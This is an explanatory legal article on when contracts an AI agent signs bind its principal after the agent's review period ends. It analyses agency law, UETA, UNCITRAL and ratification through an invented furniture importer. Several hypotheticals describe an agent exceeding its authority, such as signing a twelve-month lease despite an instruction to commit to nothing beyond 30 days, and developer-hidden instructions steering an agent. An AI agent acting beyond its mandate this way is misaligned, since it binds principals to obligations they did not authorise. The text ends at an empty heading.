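# Obligations AI Agents Enter With Third Parties That Outlast the Agent's Review Period

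## What it means for an obligation to outlast a review

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions towards a goal, such as ordering stock, negotiating a price or publishing a notice, without a person approving each step. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls such systems "autopilots", as opposed to "copilots" that produce text or images when a user asks for them. A business can give an agent a task and the powers to carry it out for a fixed period, then review the results and decide whether to continue. But during that period the agent can sign a contract or make a promise that lasts far longer, so a business that switches the agent off after a month may still owe rent for a year.

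The arrangement involves an AI agent, the principal it acts for, and a third party. The principal is a person or organisation, and the third party is anyone outside who deals with the agent, such as a supplier, landlord, worker or customer. Lawyers are familiar with the same arrangement where the agent is human. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, defines agency as the relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under that other's control. It is clearer to call someone in that position a "legal agent", because lawyers dispute whether software can ever be one. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a law textbook that a machine or computer program cannot.

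When a legal agent signs a contract for a principal whose existence the third party knows about, the contract is directly between the principal and the third party. According to *Legal Relations Between Agent and Third Party*, the agent customarily drops out of the transaction, so dismissing the agent later doesn't change the contract. If an AI agent's acts bind its principal at all, this applies even more strongly to software, because a third party can't sue a program.

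### Why principals delegate for a period

The mandate is the task and the powers that a principal gives an AI agent for a stated period. The review is the scheduled point when the principal decides whether to renew, change or end the mandate. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes delegation as including the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, as well as the work itself, with clear limits on each side's role.

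Engineers can build the time limit into the software. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes "temporal delegation", in which a permission is valid only between certain times. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of an owner, Alice, who lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two dates, after which the permission lapses. The lapse stops new trades, but if the agent agreed on the last day to buy something three months later, Alice may still have to pay for it.

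Kolt argues that complete monitoring of an agent is too expensive or takes skills that the principal lacks, and that heavy human oversight defeats the purpose of using an agent. Kolt borrows an example from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which website to use, what kinds of deal to make or which customers to pursue. A principal who settled all of that in advance and then checked every step would end up doing much of the work. Employers have long had the same problem with people, and one of their solutions is the periodic performance review.

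People who use AI agents also seem to shift from approving actions beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that when a task takes dozens of actions, repeated requests for approval cause friction and users sometimes stop paying attention to them. The company responded by letting its coding agent show the whole plan at the start, for the user to edit and approve once. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the coding agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5%, so they were still watching it.

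Stepping in later works well for code, which a programmer can usually change back, but less well for a signed contract. Only 0.8% of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled across its customers appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, so the figure is weak evidence about agents that mainly buy, sell and hire. Fortune (2026) reported that the startup Andon Labs has let such agents run a shop and a café and recruit the staff, although according to blooloop the company itself signed the shop's three-year lease.

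*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when agents from different organisations deal with each other, a principal who doesn't catch a mistaken commitment beforehand can do little to reverse it. The warning is about deals the principal never authorised. A scheduled review can also do little to reverse a deal the principal authorised but now regrets, because the review happens after the third party has accepted.

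### An invented example

In this invented example, a furniture importer lets an AI agent run its warehouse and sales in 30-day terms, with a review on the last day of each.

On day 10 of the first term, the agent signs a twelve-month contract for storage space at $4,000 a month, starting on day 30, the day of the review. On day 15 it recruits a warehouse worker, who starts on day 20. On day 22 it promises on the importer's website to provide free repairs for three years from the date of purchase. Customers buy furniture under that promise up to the review.

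The importer will have less freedom at its first review than the phrase "30-day term" suggests, even if none of these steps was a mistake. Sales may be rising, and the business may want the space and the extra help.

### The definition

An outlasting obligation is a duty to a third party, created through the AI agent before a review, that still binds the principal afterward even if the review ends the agent's mandate. One way to check for such obligations is to imagine that the importer switches the agent off on day 30 without replacing it. Anything from the first term that an outsider could still hold the importer to on day 31 is an outlasting obligation.

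Accountants face a related problem whenever they close a firm's books, and their terms are useful here, though accounting rules do not decide whom a contract binds. The *Conceptual Framework* of the IFRS Foundation, which publishes international accounting standards, describes an obligation as a duty that a firm has "no practical ability to avoid". The firm always owes this duty to someone else, but it need not know who that is.

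A contract can oblige a firm today to pay cash or perform work at a later date, so the storage contract counts even though the agent signed it 20 days before the storage was to begin. An obligation can also exist when it is unlikely to cost the firm anything, so the importer has a repair obligation even to the buyer of a table that never breaks. A firm that does not want to perform an obligation can negotiate a release, transfer the obligation to someone else or replace it with a new one. Until the firm has done one of these, the IFRS Foundation treats the obligation as still the firm's own. Ending an agent's mandate does not release, transfer or replace the obligation.

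A principal who looked only at the balance sheet on review day could miss a year of rent. On day 30 neither side has yet performed the storage contract, since the importer has paid nothing and stored nothing. Accountants call this an executory contract, a combined right and duty to exchange one thing for another. The IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets*, which covers liabilities of uncertain timing or amount, does not apply to such contracts unless they are onerous, meaning that the unavoidable costs exceed the expected benefits.

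### What nobody outside can claim

Some things that concern a principal at a review, such as money already spent, are not outlasting obligations. If the agent paid for a week of advertising and the advertisements have run, the importer cannot get the money back, but it owes nothing more. An unpaid invoice for the same advertising would be an outlasting obligation, because the importer would still have to pay it.

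A half-finished task is not in itself an obligation to a third party, though it can feel like one. If the agent stops halfway through writing a new catalogue, some effort is wasted, but no outsider has a right to the other half. The IFRS Foundation treats the future costs of running a business similarly. A factory owner who intends to fit smoke filters has no present obligation to pay for them, because the owner could avoid the expense by operating in some other way. Unfinished work should still be checked, because it may include an obligation. If a customer has paid for a wardrobe and the agent has not yet arranged the delivery, the importer owes that delivery whatever happens to the agent.

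The agent's files might contain a detailed plan for a second warehouse in the spring, with a shortlist of sites, but that plan binds nobody. Under the same accounting standard, even a decision by a company's board creates no obligation of this kind until the company has told the people affected, in terms specific enough for them to expect it to follow through. An AI agent can go from planning to commitment in seconds by emailing a landlord to accept an offer, and that email may well bind the importer.

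### What the importer still owes on day 30

The timeline below counts days from the start of the first term. It assumes that the agent's acts bound the importer.

| Day | Event | What the importer still owes on day 30 as a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The first 30-day mandate begins | Nothing |
| 10 | The agent signs the storage contract | Twelve monthly payments of $4,000 to the storage company |
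| 15 | The agent recruits the worker, who starts on day 20 | Any pay earned and not yet paid, and an employer's continuing duties under the contract and the law |
| 22 | The agent publishes the repair promise | Free repairs for customers who bought between day 22 and day 30 |
| 30 | The review takes place and the storage term begins | All of the above |
| About 395 | The storage contract ends | |
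| About 1,117 to 1,125 | The repair promise runs out for first-term customers | |

The storage contract will still be running at each of the next twelve reviews, and some of the repair promises will still be in force at each of the next 36. The worker's job has no separate line below because nobody has set an end date for it. In the IFRS Foundation's terms, the importer has no present obligation to pay future wages until the worker has done the work. But it already has an employment contract, and what it must do to end that contract depends on the terms and on local law.

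The importer's repair obligations may begin later than its promise to repair. In March 2024 the committee that interprets the accounting standard considered a manufacturer that had publicly promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions and, from a later year, to offset the rest with carbon credits. The committee concluded that publishing the promise did not by itself create a present obligation, and that the duty to offset would arise only once the manufacturer had emitted the gases it had promised to offset. By the same reasoning, the importer takes on a repair obligation with each sale. A customer who bought a chair on day 25 has a claim under the promise, but someone who might buy one on day 40 does not yet have one, and the importer can take the promise down before then. A court could date the duty differently, since the committee was deciding only what belongs in a set of accounts, but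 a promise left on the website still creates obligations after the agent that wrote it has gone.

### Three separate questions

The first question is whether the agent's acts bound the importer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that principals who want to escape liability typically argue that no agency relationship existed or that the agent exceeded its authority. If the importer won either argument against the storage company, and had not accepted the contract in the meantime, it would not owe the twelve payments.

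If a duty does bind, the next question is what it would cost to be released from it. The importer can negotiate a release with one storage company, but not with every customer who bought a sofa in the last week of the term. Some duties may cost less to perform than to get out of, and then it matters how much harder they are to perform without the agent that took them on.

Whether to renew the agent is a third question, and a large bill can easily distort the answer. Kolt points out that ending an AI agent may be costly where stopping its work would cause heavy economic losses. But the importer owes the storage company $4,000 a month in rent whether it keeps the agent or not, so the size of that debt is no reason to keep it. The importer would have a reason only if the agent made some difference to performing the contract or getting out of it.

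## How the law ties an AI agent's acts to its principal

The furniture importer owes twelve months' rent only if the AI agent's signature on the storage contract counts as the importer's. Lawyers have two main ways to make that connection. On the tool view, the agent is an instrument like a fax machine, and whatever it sends is its user's act. On the agency view, courts apply the rules for human representatives to the software, directly or by analogy, and ask whether it had authority to bind the principal.

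The choice hardly matters if the importer wanted the contract, but it does matter if the importer had set a private limit. Suppose the importer told the agent on day 0 to sign nothing lasting more than 30 days. The agent signed the twelve-month contract anyway, and the storage company never saw the instruction.

### The software as a tool

The tool view is older than today's AI agents. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) is a model law that most US states have enacted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to messages, without a person's review. Section 14 allows two such programs to form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or looked at the terms. It also allows a program to form a contract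 with a person. So the importer can't escape the storage contract merely by showing that nobody at the firm read it.

Forming a contract normally requires intention. When a machine forms one, the official commentary finds that intention in the machine's programming and use. Under Section 9, an electronic signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the commentary counts the output of a person's electronic agent among that person's acts. In one of its examples, a computer sends out a purchase order in its owner's name when stock reaches a certain level, and the order is the owner's act, just as if an authorized employee had typed it.

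Attribution determines only whose act it was. The act's legal effect depends on the circumstances and on ordinary contract law, which UETA does not change.

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws had in mind machines that could act only within preset programming. But in its commentary it also anticipated programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to read the definition accordingly. The importer would seem to have only a weak argument that the rule doesn't cover an agent that picks a storage company and negotiates the terms. The definition already assumes that no human reviews what the program does, and nothing in the commentary suggests that a more capable program would release its user.

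The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, from the United Nations commission that drafts model trade laws (UNCITRAL, 2025), leaves less room for that argument. It binds nobody until a country enacts it. It expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, which can respond differently to the same input. Under article 7, the two sides to a contract can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is. If they haven't, the action counts as the act of the person who uses the system for that purpose, and that person can't disown it solely because the outcome was unexpected.

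The guide that accompanies the model law lists factors a court might use to identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. All three point to the importer. They would even if the importer rented the agent from a software company, because UNCITRAL distinguishes the person using a system from the business that offers it as a service. The importer might have a claim against the software company for a faulty product, but this would not cancel the storage contract.

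### Why software may not be a legal agent

Deborah DeMott, the law professor who drafted the American Law Institute's 2006 *Restatement* of agency law as its sole reporter, also regards AI agents as tools. Her 2026 article *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* reaches this view by asking what agency requires. Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026) sets out DeMott's argument and disputes one part of it.

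According to Mik, DeMott starts from the familiar definition of agency, which requires two persons, the consent of both and control by the principal. The agent also owes the principal loyalty and needs its own assets because it is liable for losses it causes to the principal or to outsiders. An AI agent, however sophisticated, is not a person and has no legal capacity, so it can't be a party to the relationship. DeMott concludes that it is "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user".

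The argument depends mostly on personhood. The importer clearly controls the agent, since it can rewrite the agent's instructions or switch it off. But the agent cannot consent or own assets, because the law does not treat software as a person. Mik adds that legal capacity comes from a legislature's decision, not from computing power.

Kolt gives some reasons to think the position is less secure. The *Restatement* rules out computer programs as agents only "at present", and it cites a single article in support while leaving out earlier work that disagreed. Some older scholarship also relied on the idea that programs merely follow their programming, which Kolt considers outdated now that AI systems can deceive and manipulate people. But new software capabilities don't answer DeMott, who considers a tool's complexity legally irrelevant. A critic would have to show that agency doesn't require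 two persons, or persuade a legislature to create a new kind of legal person.

*The Phantom Agent*, a 2026 article from Stanford, concludes that using agency law to attribute an AI system's conduct to a principal would serve the practical purposes of legal personhood without granting it. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, finds current agency law inadequate for AI agents but would rework its tools rather than abandon them. DeMott objects that borrowing selectively from agency law can separate legal terms from the detailed rules that give them meaning.

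One of those rules could be expensive for principals, because the law normally treats them as knowing the material facts that their agents know. If the rule applied to software, and the importer's agent had read an email on day 9 about flooding at the storage site, a court could treat the importer as having known about the flooding when it signed. Mik is wary of applying the rule to software, partly because it is difficult to extract what a neural network "knows".

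### Whether the customer sees two parties

DeMott does keep one part of agency law, apparent authority. Apparent authority rests on what an outsider reasonably believes because of the principal's own words or conduct, whereas actual authority rests on what the principal has communicated to the agent. DeMott suggests that apparent authority could provide "anchor points for liability" when someone presents a tool to outsiders as if it were a representative. This could help the storage company, which can't see the agent's instructions or tell whether the software is following them.

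Mik has two objections. First, if the software is a tool, its user is already responsible, so the extra doctrine is redundant. Second, apparent authority requires the outsider to perceive two entities, one of which seems to have power to act for the other. Mik doubts that a customer using a shopping bot on Amazon would distinguish the bot from Amazon. The Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt v Air Canada* likewise treated an airline's chatbot as part of its website. The doctrine would be even harder to apply if customers couldn't see the software or if both sides used AI agents.

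This reply works better for a bot on a company's own website than for the importer's agent. The storage company will probably see the agent and the importer as two parties if the agent emails under its own name, describes itself as the importer's purchasing assistant and mentions that it has to check something with the owner, but probably not if the same software sends a signed form in the importer's name. So whether apparent authority can apply may depend on how the importer presents the agent.

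### Agency law as a guide to problems

Kolt instead uses agency law as an "analytic lens" for finding what can go wrong with AI agents, and doesn't examine how courts should apply it to them. One problem is that open-ended instructions, such as an order to make $1 million, leave gaps. A human agent must interpret such an instruction reasonably, and sometimes has to ask the principal what it means. Kolt expects AI agents to need something similar, and suggests training them to be uncertain about what their principals want, so that they ask more often.

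An instruction to "run the warehouse for 30 days" is ambiguous. It could mean that the agent should stop work after 30 days, or that it should make no commitments lasting longer than that. An agent that noticed the ambiguity could ask before signing. But identifying the ambiguity doesn't settle who pays if the agent guesses wrong.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, criticize Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals and neglecting the protection that agency law gives third parties. If principals could keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the rest, nobody could safely deal with an agent. This matters here because the importer, having second thoughts on day 30, would like to disown a contract.

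They too oppose applying agency law directly to software. Instead, they treat it as a list of harms and look for engineering that avoids them. They mainly compare how each field enforces limits. A human agent who exceeds their authority may lose pay, become personally liable on the deal or have to pay damages, and fear of this keeps most agents within their authority. Software has no such fear, but a programmer can require it to report what it has done and leave it little room to disobey, whereas a person can keep quiet.

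Desai and Riedl also note that an AI agent can't buy anything online without the seller's cooperation, usually through an application programming interface (API), a defined channel for requests between programs. They argue that software can ensure an outsider knows who the principal is and how far the agent's powers extend, while the law has to rely on human agents to disclose this honestly. The importer's agent might, for example, send its 30-day limit with every booking request, and the storage company's system could reject anything longer. This would be much better than a private instruction because the storage company would learn of the limit before agreeing to anything. It would do little for a contract made by email with a company that has no such system.

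### The storage contract on each view

If the agent is a tool, the importer can't really argue that the agent exceeded its authority, because a tool has no authority to exceed. The 30-day instruction is then more like a setting on a machine. If the machine failed to apply the setting, the importer used a faulty machine, and the contract is still the importer's act. The importer could try to prove that a hacker sent the acceptance, or rely on a general rule of contract law such as mistake, but neither defence depends on the agent having had a time limit.

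On the agency view, the instruction matters because it may mean the agent had no actual authority to sign for twelve months. The storage company would then have to show apparent authority. The table gives the likely result in three versions of the story. In each, the agent has broken the same 30-day instruction.

| What the storage company knew | If the agent is a tool | If agency rules apply |
|---|---|---|
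| It had seen the 30-day limit | The importer probably owes nothing, under ordinary contract law | The importer probably owes nothing |
| It had not seen the limit, and the importer had introduced the agent as its warehouse manager | The importer owes the rent | The importer probably owes the rent, through apparent authority |
| It had not seen the limit, and had only the agent's word that it acted for the importer | The importer probably owes the rent | The importer probably owes nothing |

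The tool view and the agency view give different results only in the last row. On the tool view, the importer is bound because the acceptance came from its own system. On the agency view, an agent can't create apparent authority by its own claims alone, and the importer had done nothing to make the storage company believe the agent had authority. The importer is therefore not bound, and the storage company bears the loss.

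Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar whom Kolt quotes, thinks one reason not to use agency law for AI is that a principal isn't liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. The doctrine therefore stops holding the principal liable just when software behaves in ways its user did not direct. Others have suggested that the case for agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous. For obligations that outlast a review, Chesterman's view seems stronger, because the principal chose the software and can test or restrict it, while the storage company may know nothing about it.

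Even on the tool view, a time limit can matter if it restricts the authority of the person operating the tool. A company acts through people, and UNCITRAL notes that a person may use an automated system on someone else's behalf, in which case agency law still applies. Suppose the importer's warehouse manager set up the AI agent, and the importer had forbidden the manager to make commitments of more than 30 days. The importer could then argue that the manager had no authority to make the contract, whether through software or otherwise. The storage company could reply that the manager appeared to have that authority, so the importer would be no better off than if the manager had signed by hand.

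Putting the limit into an agreement with the other side is more dependable. UNCITRAL's rule on agreed procedures would let the importer and the storage company settle in advance how to attribute the agent's messages. They might agree, for instance, that an acceptance of more than 30 days counts as the importer's only if a named person has countersigned it. The importer would need such an agreement with each supplier, or would need to trade on a platform whose rules set the procedure for everyone.

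### What courts have decided

US law has not settled who is responsible for an AI agent's actions, according to *Agentic AI Part II* by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The firm expects courts to apply existing law, including agency law, product liability and the terms of the parties' contracts, and doubts that they will treat AI agents as independent legal actors.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American discrimination case about hiring software, the court allowed a claim to proceed on the theory that Workday, the software's supplier, had acted as an agent of the employers using it. Chang (2026) argues that this theory rests on the *Restatement*, and so doesn't depend on federal guidance on AI in hiring that the government has since withdrawn. But the alleged agent was Workday itself, and a company is a person in law, so the ruling doesn't affect DeMott's argument about software.

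*Moffatt* concerned a statement on an airline's website, and *Quoine v B2C2*, in Singapore, concerned trading programs that followed fixed rules. None of these three cases decided whether a time limit known only to the principal and its software can defeat a longer contract. A well-advised storage company would therefore argue that the contract was the importer's own act and, failing that, that the agent had authority to make it. The importer's private limit does not answer the first argument, so it can help the importer only if the court turns to the law of authority.

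## Actual authority under a mandate with an end date

If a court applies agency law to the importer's software at all, the storage company will want to prove actual authority. The importer will reply that it authorized the agent for only 30 days, and that such an agent can't sign a one-year contract.

That reply confuses the length of the agent's mandate with the length of the contracts it makes. An end date settles when the agent must stop making contracts, but usually not how long those contracts may last. Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an agent has actual authority to take a step if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to take that step. The test applies when the agent acts. The agent made the storage contract on day 10, with 20 days left in its mandate. If it had authority that day, the contract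 binds the importer for the full year, whatever happens to the agent later.

### When permission to act ends

Actual authority can end in several ways, most obviously by agreement. Under section 3.09, authority the importer gives for 30 days ends after 30 days. The importer can also revoke it sooner, even if it promised the agent the full 30 days, but under section 3.10 the revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. If the importer emails "stop" at noon on day 10 and the agent opens the message at 2 p.m., the agent still had authority for anything it properly signed at 1 p.m.

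Under section 3.09, authority also ends, even if no one cancels it, once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Suppose the agent reads an email on day 8 in which the importer's largest customer cancels its orders. Even if the importer asked for more space on day 0, the agent should realise that the request no longer stands, and it may no longer have authority to sign a storage contract on day 10.

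None of these events helps with the importer's real complaint, which is about the length of the contract and not its date.

Trust law deals with this point more directly. A trustee manages property for someone else's benefit, often until a set date or event. Maine's trust code, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, allows a trustee to enter a lease "for a period within or extending beyond the duration of the trust". The Montana Code Annotated's *72-34-321. Leases* (2005) uses nearly the same wording. In the Texas case *Myrick v. Moody Nat'l Bank* (2011), a beneficiary sued because a trustee had signed a lease that would outlast the trust. The appeal court sided with the trustee because Texas law allows such leases unless the trust document provides otherwise, and this document didn't.

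A legislature can also limit the length of the commitment. In *G.R. No. 2070* (1906), the Philippine Supreme Court applied a rule that an administrator without special powers could not lease out property for more than six years. The administrator had granted a ten-year lease, and the court held that only the four years beyond the limit were invalid.

These cases apply to the importer only by analogy. A statute gave the trustees express permission, presumably because lawmakers did not think it would otherwise be implied. An AI agent has only its instructions, so its actual authority depends on how a court reads them.

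### Three instructions

Actual authority can be express or implied. Express authority covers what the principal told the agent to do. Implied authority covers what is "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a law school textbook that reproduces this rule from section 2.02, gives the example of someone who agrees to drive a package across the country. That person may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf even if the principal never mentioned it.

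Two American cases show how far an agent's authority extends. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which roofers bought and opened packages of shingles printed with purchase terms, including an arbitration clause. The court held that accepting the terms was incidental to buying and installing the shingles, so the clause bound the homeowners who had hired the roofers. In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises*, which Open Casebook reprints, a son had authority to sign the papers a nursing home required to admit his mother. But the home also gave him an optional arbitration agreement, and Nebraska's highest court held that his authority didn't extend to it.

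So it matters whether the agent had to accept a twelve-month term to rent the storage space. If every storage company nearby requires a year, the term resembles the terms on the shingles. If the company offered a monthly contract and the agent chose the longer one, the importer can compare it to the optional agreement.

The agent's authority also depends on what the importer asked for. Suppose first that the instruction was "run the warehouse this month". Desai and Riedl imagine a similar request, in which a business owner asks software to publish social media posts "for the next two weeks". That sets when the software posts, but not whether a post may offer customers a discount for the next two years. The importer's instruction clearly authorises the agent to buy packing tape and pay for deliveries. Signing the storage contract is much harder to justify, because the storage begins on day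 30 and provides no space during the month. The agent would need some further fact, such as a large shipment due on day 31 that needed storage. Open Casebook gives the example of an assistant who is handed $5 to fetch a coffee and instead buys a $12,000 espresso machine, so that the boss will always have good coffee. The assistant probably has no authority to do that, and an agent that arranges next year's storage when asked to run the warehouse this month isn't in a much better position.

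An instruction to "cut storage costs" gives the agent more discretion, because long contracts are often cheaper per month. Suppose the importer pays $5,000 a month for its present space on a monthly contract, and the new space would replace it for $4,000 a month on a year-long contract. Over a year, the importer would pay $48,000 instead of $60,000. But if it needed the space for only nine months, the monthly contract would have cost $45,000, so the year-long contract would have raised its costs. The agent's reading of the instruction is reasonable only if the agent had grounds to expect the importer to need the space for at least ten months. If the new space was in addition to the old, the contract didn't cut storage costs.

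The third instruction, "sign nothing longer than the term", rules out the twelve-month contract, and the agent can't use implied authority to get around an express prohibition. The instruction still has gaps. A 30-day contract signed on day 29 is no longer than the term, yet it would tie the importer down for most of the next one. The wording also doesn't clearly cover the worker's job, which has no fixed length, or the repair promise, which the agent published without signing anything. Section 2.02 gives priority to any meaning the agent knows the principal intends. If the importer had explained that it wanted to be free to change course at each review, the agent should have understood the instruction to cover all three.

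The importer can't rely on an intention it never conveyed. Kleinberger (2011), in *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*, illustrates this with Henry II, who asked in frustration whether nobody would rid him of Thomas Becket. Four barons killed the archbishop, and Henry protested that he had never intended it. In Kleinberger's view, the barons were still his agents because they had reasonably interpreted his words as a request. An importer that tells its software "I never want to think about storage again" similarly risks having its words reasonably interpreted as a request it didn't intend.

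### When the reader is a model

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) points out that lawyers and computer scientists both face incomplete instructions, and both want an agent to do what its principal desires and no more. When instructions are incomplete, the legal test is what the agent reasonably believed. For a model, it isn't obvious what would count as a belief or whose standard of reasonableness applies.

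A court could look for the belief in the agent's logs. The agent might have written, just before signing, that the importer "probably wants a long-term solution". But a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of why it produced an output, and some systems don't keep a record of that reasoning.

A court could also have an expert give the same model the same instruction 100 times and count how often it signs for a year. If it did so 95 times, that would suggest the agent hadn't malfunctioned on day 10. It wouldn't show that the agent's reading of the instruction was reasonable, because a model can make the same mistake every time. If frequency were the test, a badly trained model could have wider authority than a well-trained one.

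A better test is probably what a competent warehouse manager would have understood from the same messages and files. The *Restatement* already refers to a reasonable person in the agent's position, and the importer and the storage company could both argue that question without hiring a machine learning expert. The comparison would still be imperfect, because a human manager might remember that the owner hated the last long lease, while the agent would have this information only if someone had written it down where the agent could find it.

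Not everything that influences a model counts as an instruction from its principal. Open Casebook describes an assistant who reads in a magazine that bosses like their assistants to bring them coffee, then buys a coffee on the boss's account. The assistant probably has no authority to do this, because the belief came from the magazine, not the boss. Similarly, a model that has learned from its training data that businesses often rent by the year can't treat this as permission from the importer. The knowledge is still relevant if the importer has asked for storage, since an agent may normally carry out the principal's request in the usual way.

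Instructions from the software's developer raise a similar problem. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer who configures a shopping agent, through instructions the user never sees, to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. If hidden instructions had steered the importer's agent towards annual contracts, they couldn't widen the agent's actual authority, because they wouldn't be the importer's words. The importer might have trouble proving that the instructions steered the agent, though, since it can't see them.

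### Authority through acquiescence

A principal can also give authority by not objecting to what its agent does. The leading English case is *Hely-Hutchinson v Brayhead Ltd*, reported in 1968. Brayhead's chairman, Mr Richards, had promised on its behalf to guarantee a debt and to cover certain losses of Lord Suirdale, who was investing in another company. Brayhead later refused to pay. Its board had never authorised the two contracts, and his position as chairman did not in itself give him the power to make them.

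But Richards also acted as the company's chief executive. He often committed it to contracts without the board's knowledge and reported them afterwards, and the board went along with this for many months. The trial judge held that Richards had apparent authority. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Denning found that he also had actual authority, which the board had given him by its conduct.

Periodic reviews of an AI agent could easily follow the same course. Suppose the importer's agent signs a six-month contract for packaging in its first term and a twelve-month contract with a delivery firm in its second. The importer reads about each contract at the next review and renews the mandate without comment. By the third term, the agent has good reason to think that long contracts are acceptable. A comment to section 2.02 of the *Restatement* supports this, since it treats the principal's knowledge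 of similar past acts and acquiescence in them as relevant.

The argument wouldn't apply to the storage contract, because the agent signed it in its first term, before any review. It would also be weaker for an agent that starts each term with an empty memory, because that agent can't have drawn any conclusion from earlier reviews it has no record of. The importer could prevent the problem by objecting to the packaging contract at the first review, even if it decided to keep the contract.

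### Adopting a deal at the review

An importer can still choose to take on the storage contract even if its agent had no authority to make it. This is ratification, which the American Law Institute defines in section 4.01 as affirming someone else's earlier act, so that the act has the same effect as if an agent with actual authority had done it.

DeMott, in *Ratification*, compares the power to ratify to an option, because the principal can wait and see how the market moves. On day 10, the agent agreed to pay $4,000 a month. If similar space costs $4,500 by day 30, the importer can ratify and save $6,000 over the year. If the price has fallen to $3,500, the importer can reject the contract and save the same amount by renting elsewhere. Meanwhile, the storage company may have turned other customers away.

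Legal systems limit this advantage in different ways, and some of these limits may take effect before a monthly review. The storage company can withdraw before the importer ratifies in the United States, but not in England. German law lets it demand an answer and treats two weeks of silence as a refusal. If a German storage company sent such a demand on day 12, the importer would have to reply by day 26, four days before the agent's work was due for review.

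A principal must know the material facts before it can ratify. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for American federal courts, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events. An older treatise reproduced in Chest of Books' *What Amounts To Ratification* describes a company that paid an employee's wages without knowing that someone had also made an unauthorized promise to pay his house rent. Paying the wages didn't ratify the promise about the rent. Likewise, if the agent's report for the review lists "storage, $4,000" but omits the twelve-month term, the importer doesn't ratify a year's contract by paying the first invoice.

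If the report sets out the full terms, the importer has to be more careful, because a court can infer consent when a principal knowingly accepts and keeps the benefit of an unauthorised deal. An importer that reads the report on day 30, moves its sofas into the new space on day 31 and pays the rent will struggle to argue in month four that it never agreed. The storage company would raise ratification, since according to DeMott, third parties are almost always the ones who rely on it in American practice.

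Silence alone usually doesn't ratify a contract, but it can if past dealings give the other side good reason to take it as acceptance, for instance because the importer has let every earlier contract stand. Even if the importer hasn't ratified the contract, section 4.08 may prevent it from denying ratification if it gave the impression of having accepted the contract and the storage company relied on that impression to its detriment.

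Some owners ratify as a matter of policy. Desai and Riedl mention an entrepreneur who used AI tools to set up a shopping site, produce advertisements and handle customer service. When the software quoted wrong prices, he honoured them. If those quotes didn't already bind his business, honouring them had the same effect as ratification.

The importer can't ratify only the good part of a contract. It can't keep three months of storage at $4,000 and drop the other nine, because the storage company never offered that. Dutch law makes a limited exception, and may require a third party to accept part of a deal to reduce its own losses. Ratification also covers how the agent got the deal. If the agent falsely told the storage company that the importer kept no flammable varnish, an importer that ratifies the contract takes on the legal consequences of that false statement.

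In the United States, a principal who ratifies only to avoid a greater loss keeps its claims against the agent, but those claims are worth little when the agent is software with no money. The importer might instead ask the software's supplier for compensation, and could probably do so without accidentally ratifying the contract. In a Colorado case that DeMott discusses, a lawyer settled a client's injury claim without permission and stole the $25,000. The client recovered that sum from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that he had thereby accepted the settlement. The court held that taking the money from the fund didn't clearly amount to ratification.

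### Whether the agent's knowledge counts as the importer's

Section 5.03 of the *Restatement* charges a principal with material facts that its agent knew or had reason to know. In the shingles case, the homeowners had never seen the arbitration clause, but their roofers had opened the packages, so the rule was a second reason for holding the homeowners to it.

DeMott counts this rule among the risks of treating AI agents as legal agents. Mik reports that DeMott also thinks the rule could "simplify litigation", because outsiders find it hard to prove what a company knew, and could make the opacity of AI systems less of an obstacle. Mik replies that the doctrine was made for knowledge in human brains, not in the weights of a neural network. A business could be charged with knowing every fact its software had processed or inferred, and perhaps facts the software could have inferred.

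Mik's doubt about extracting such knowledge is strongest for facts that a model absorbed in training. It is weaker for the email about flooding that the importer's agent read on day 9, because a log can show that the agent opened it. Cases in between are harder. An agent with access to ten years of the importer's email could search all of it in minutes, so a court would have to decide whether the agent had "reason to know" everything in those emails or only what its task gave it cause to look up.

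The rule also fits badly with ratification. An agent will nearly always know the terms of a contract it has signed. If that knowledge counted as the importer's at the review, the importer could almost never claim to have ratified in ignorance, and the requirement of knowledge would mean little. The Ninth Circuit's phrase about a conscious decision suggests that courts should look instead at what the people reviewing the contract actually knew. That test might tempt an importer not to read the agent's reports closely. But if the importer keeps using the space and paying the invoices, the storage company can still argue that it reasonably believed the importer had accepted the contract.

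## Apparent authority before and after the mandate ends

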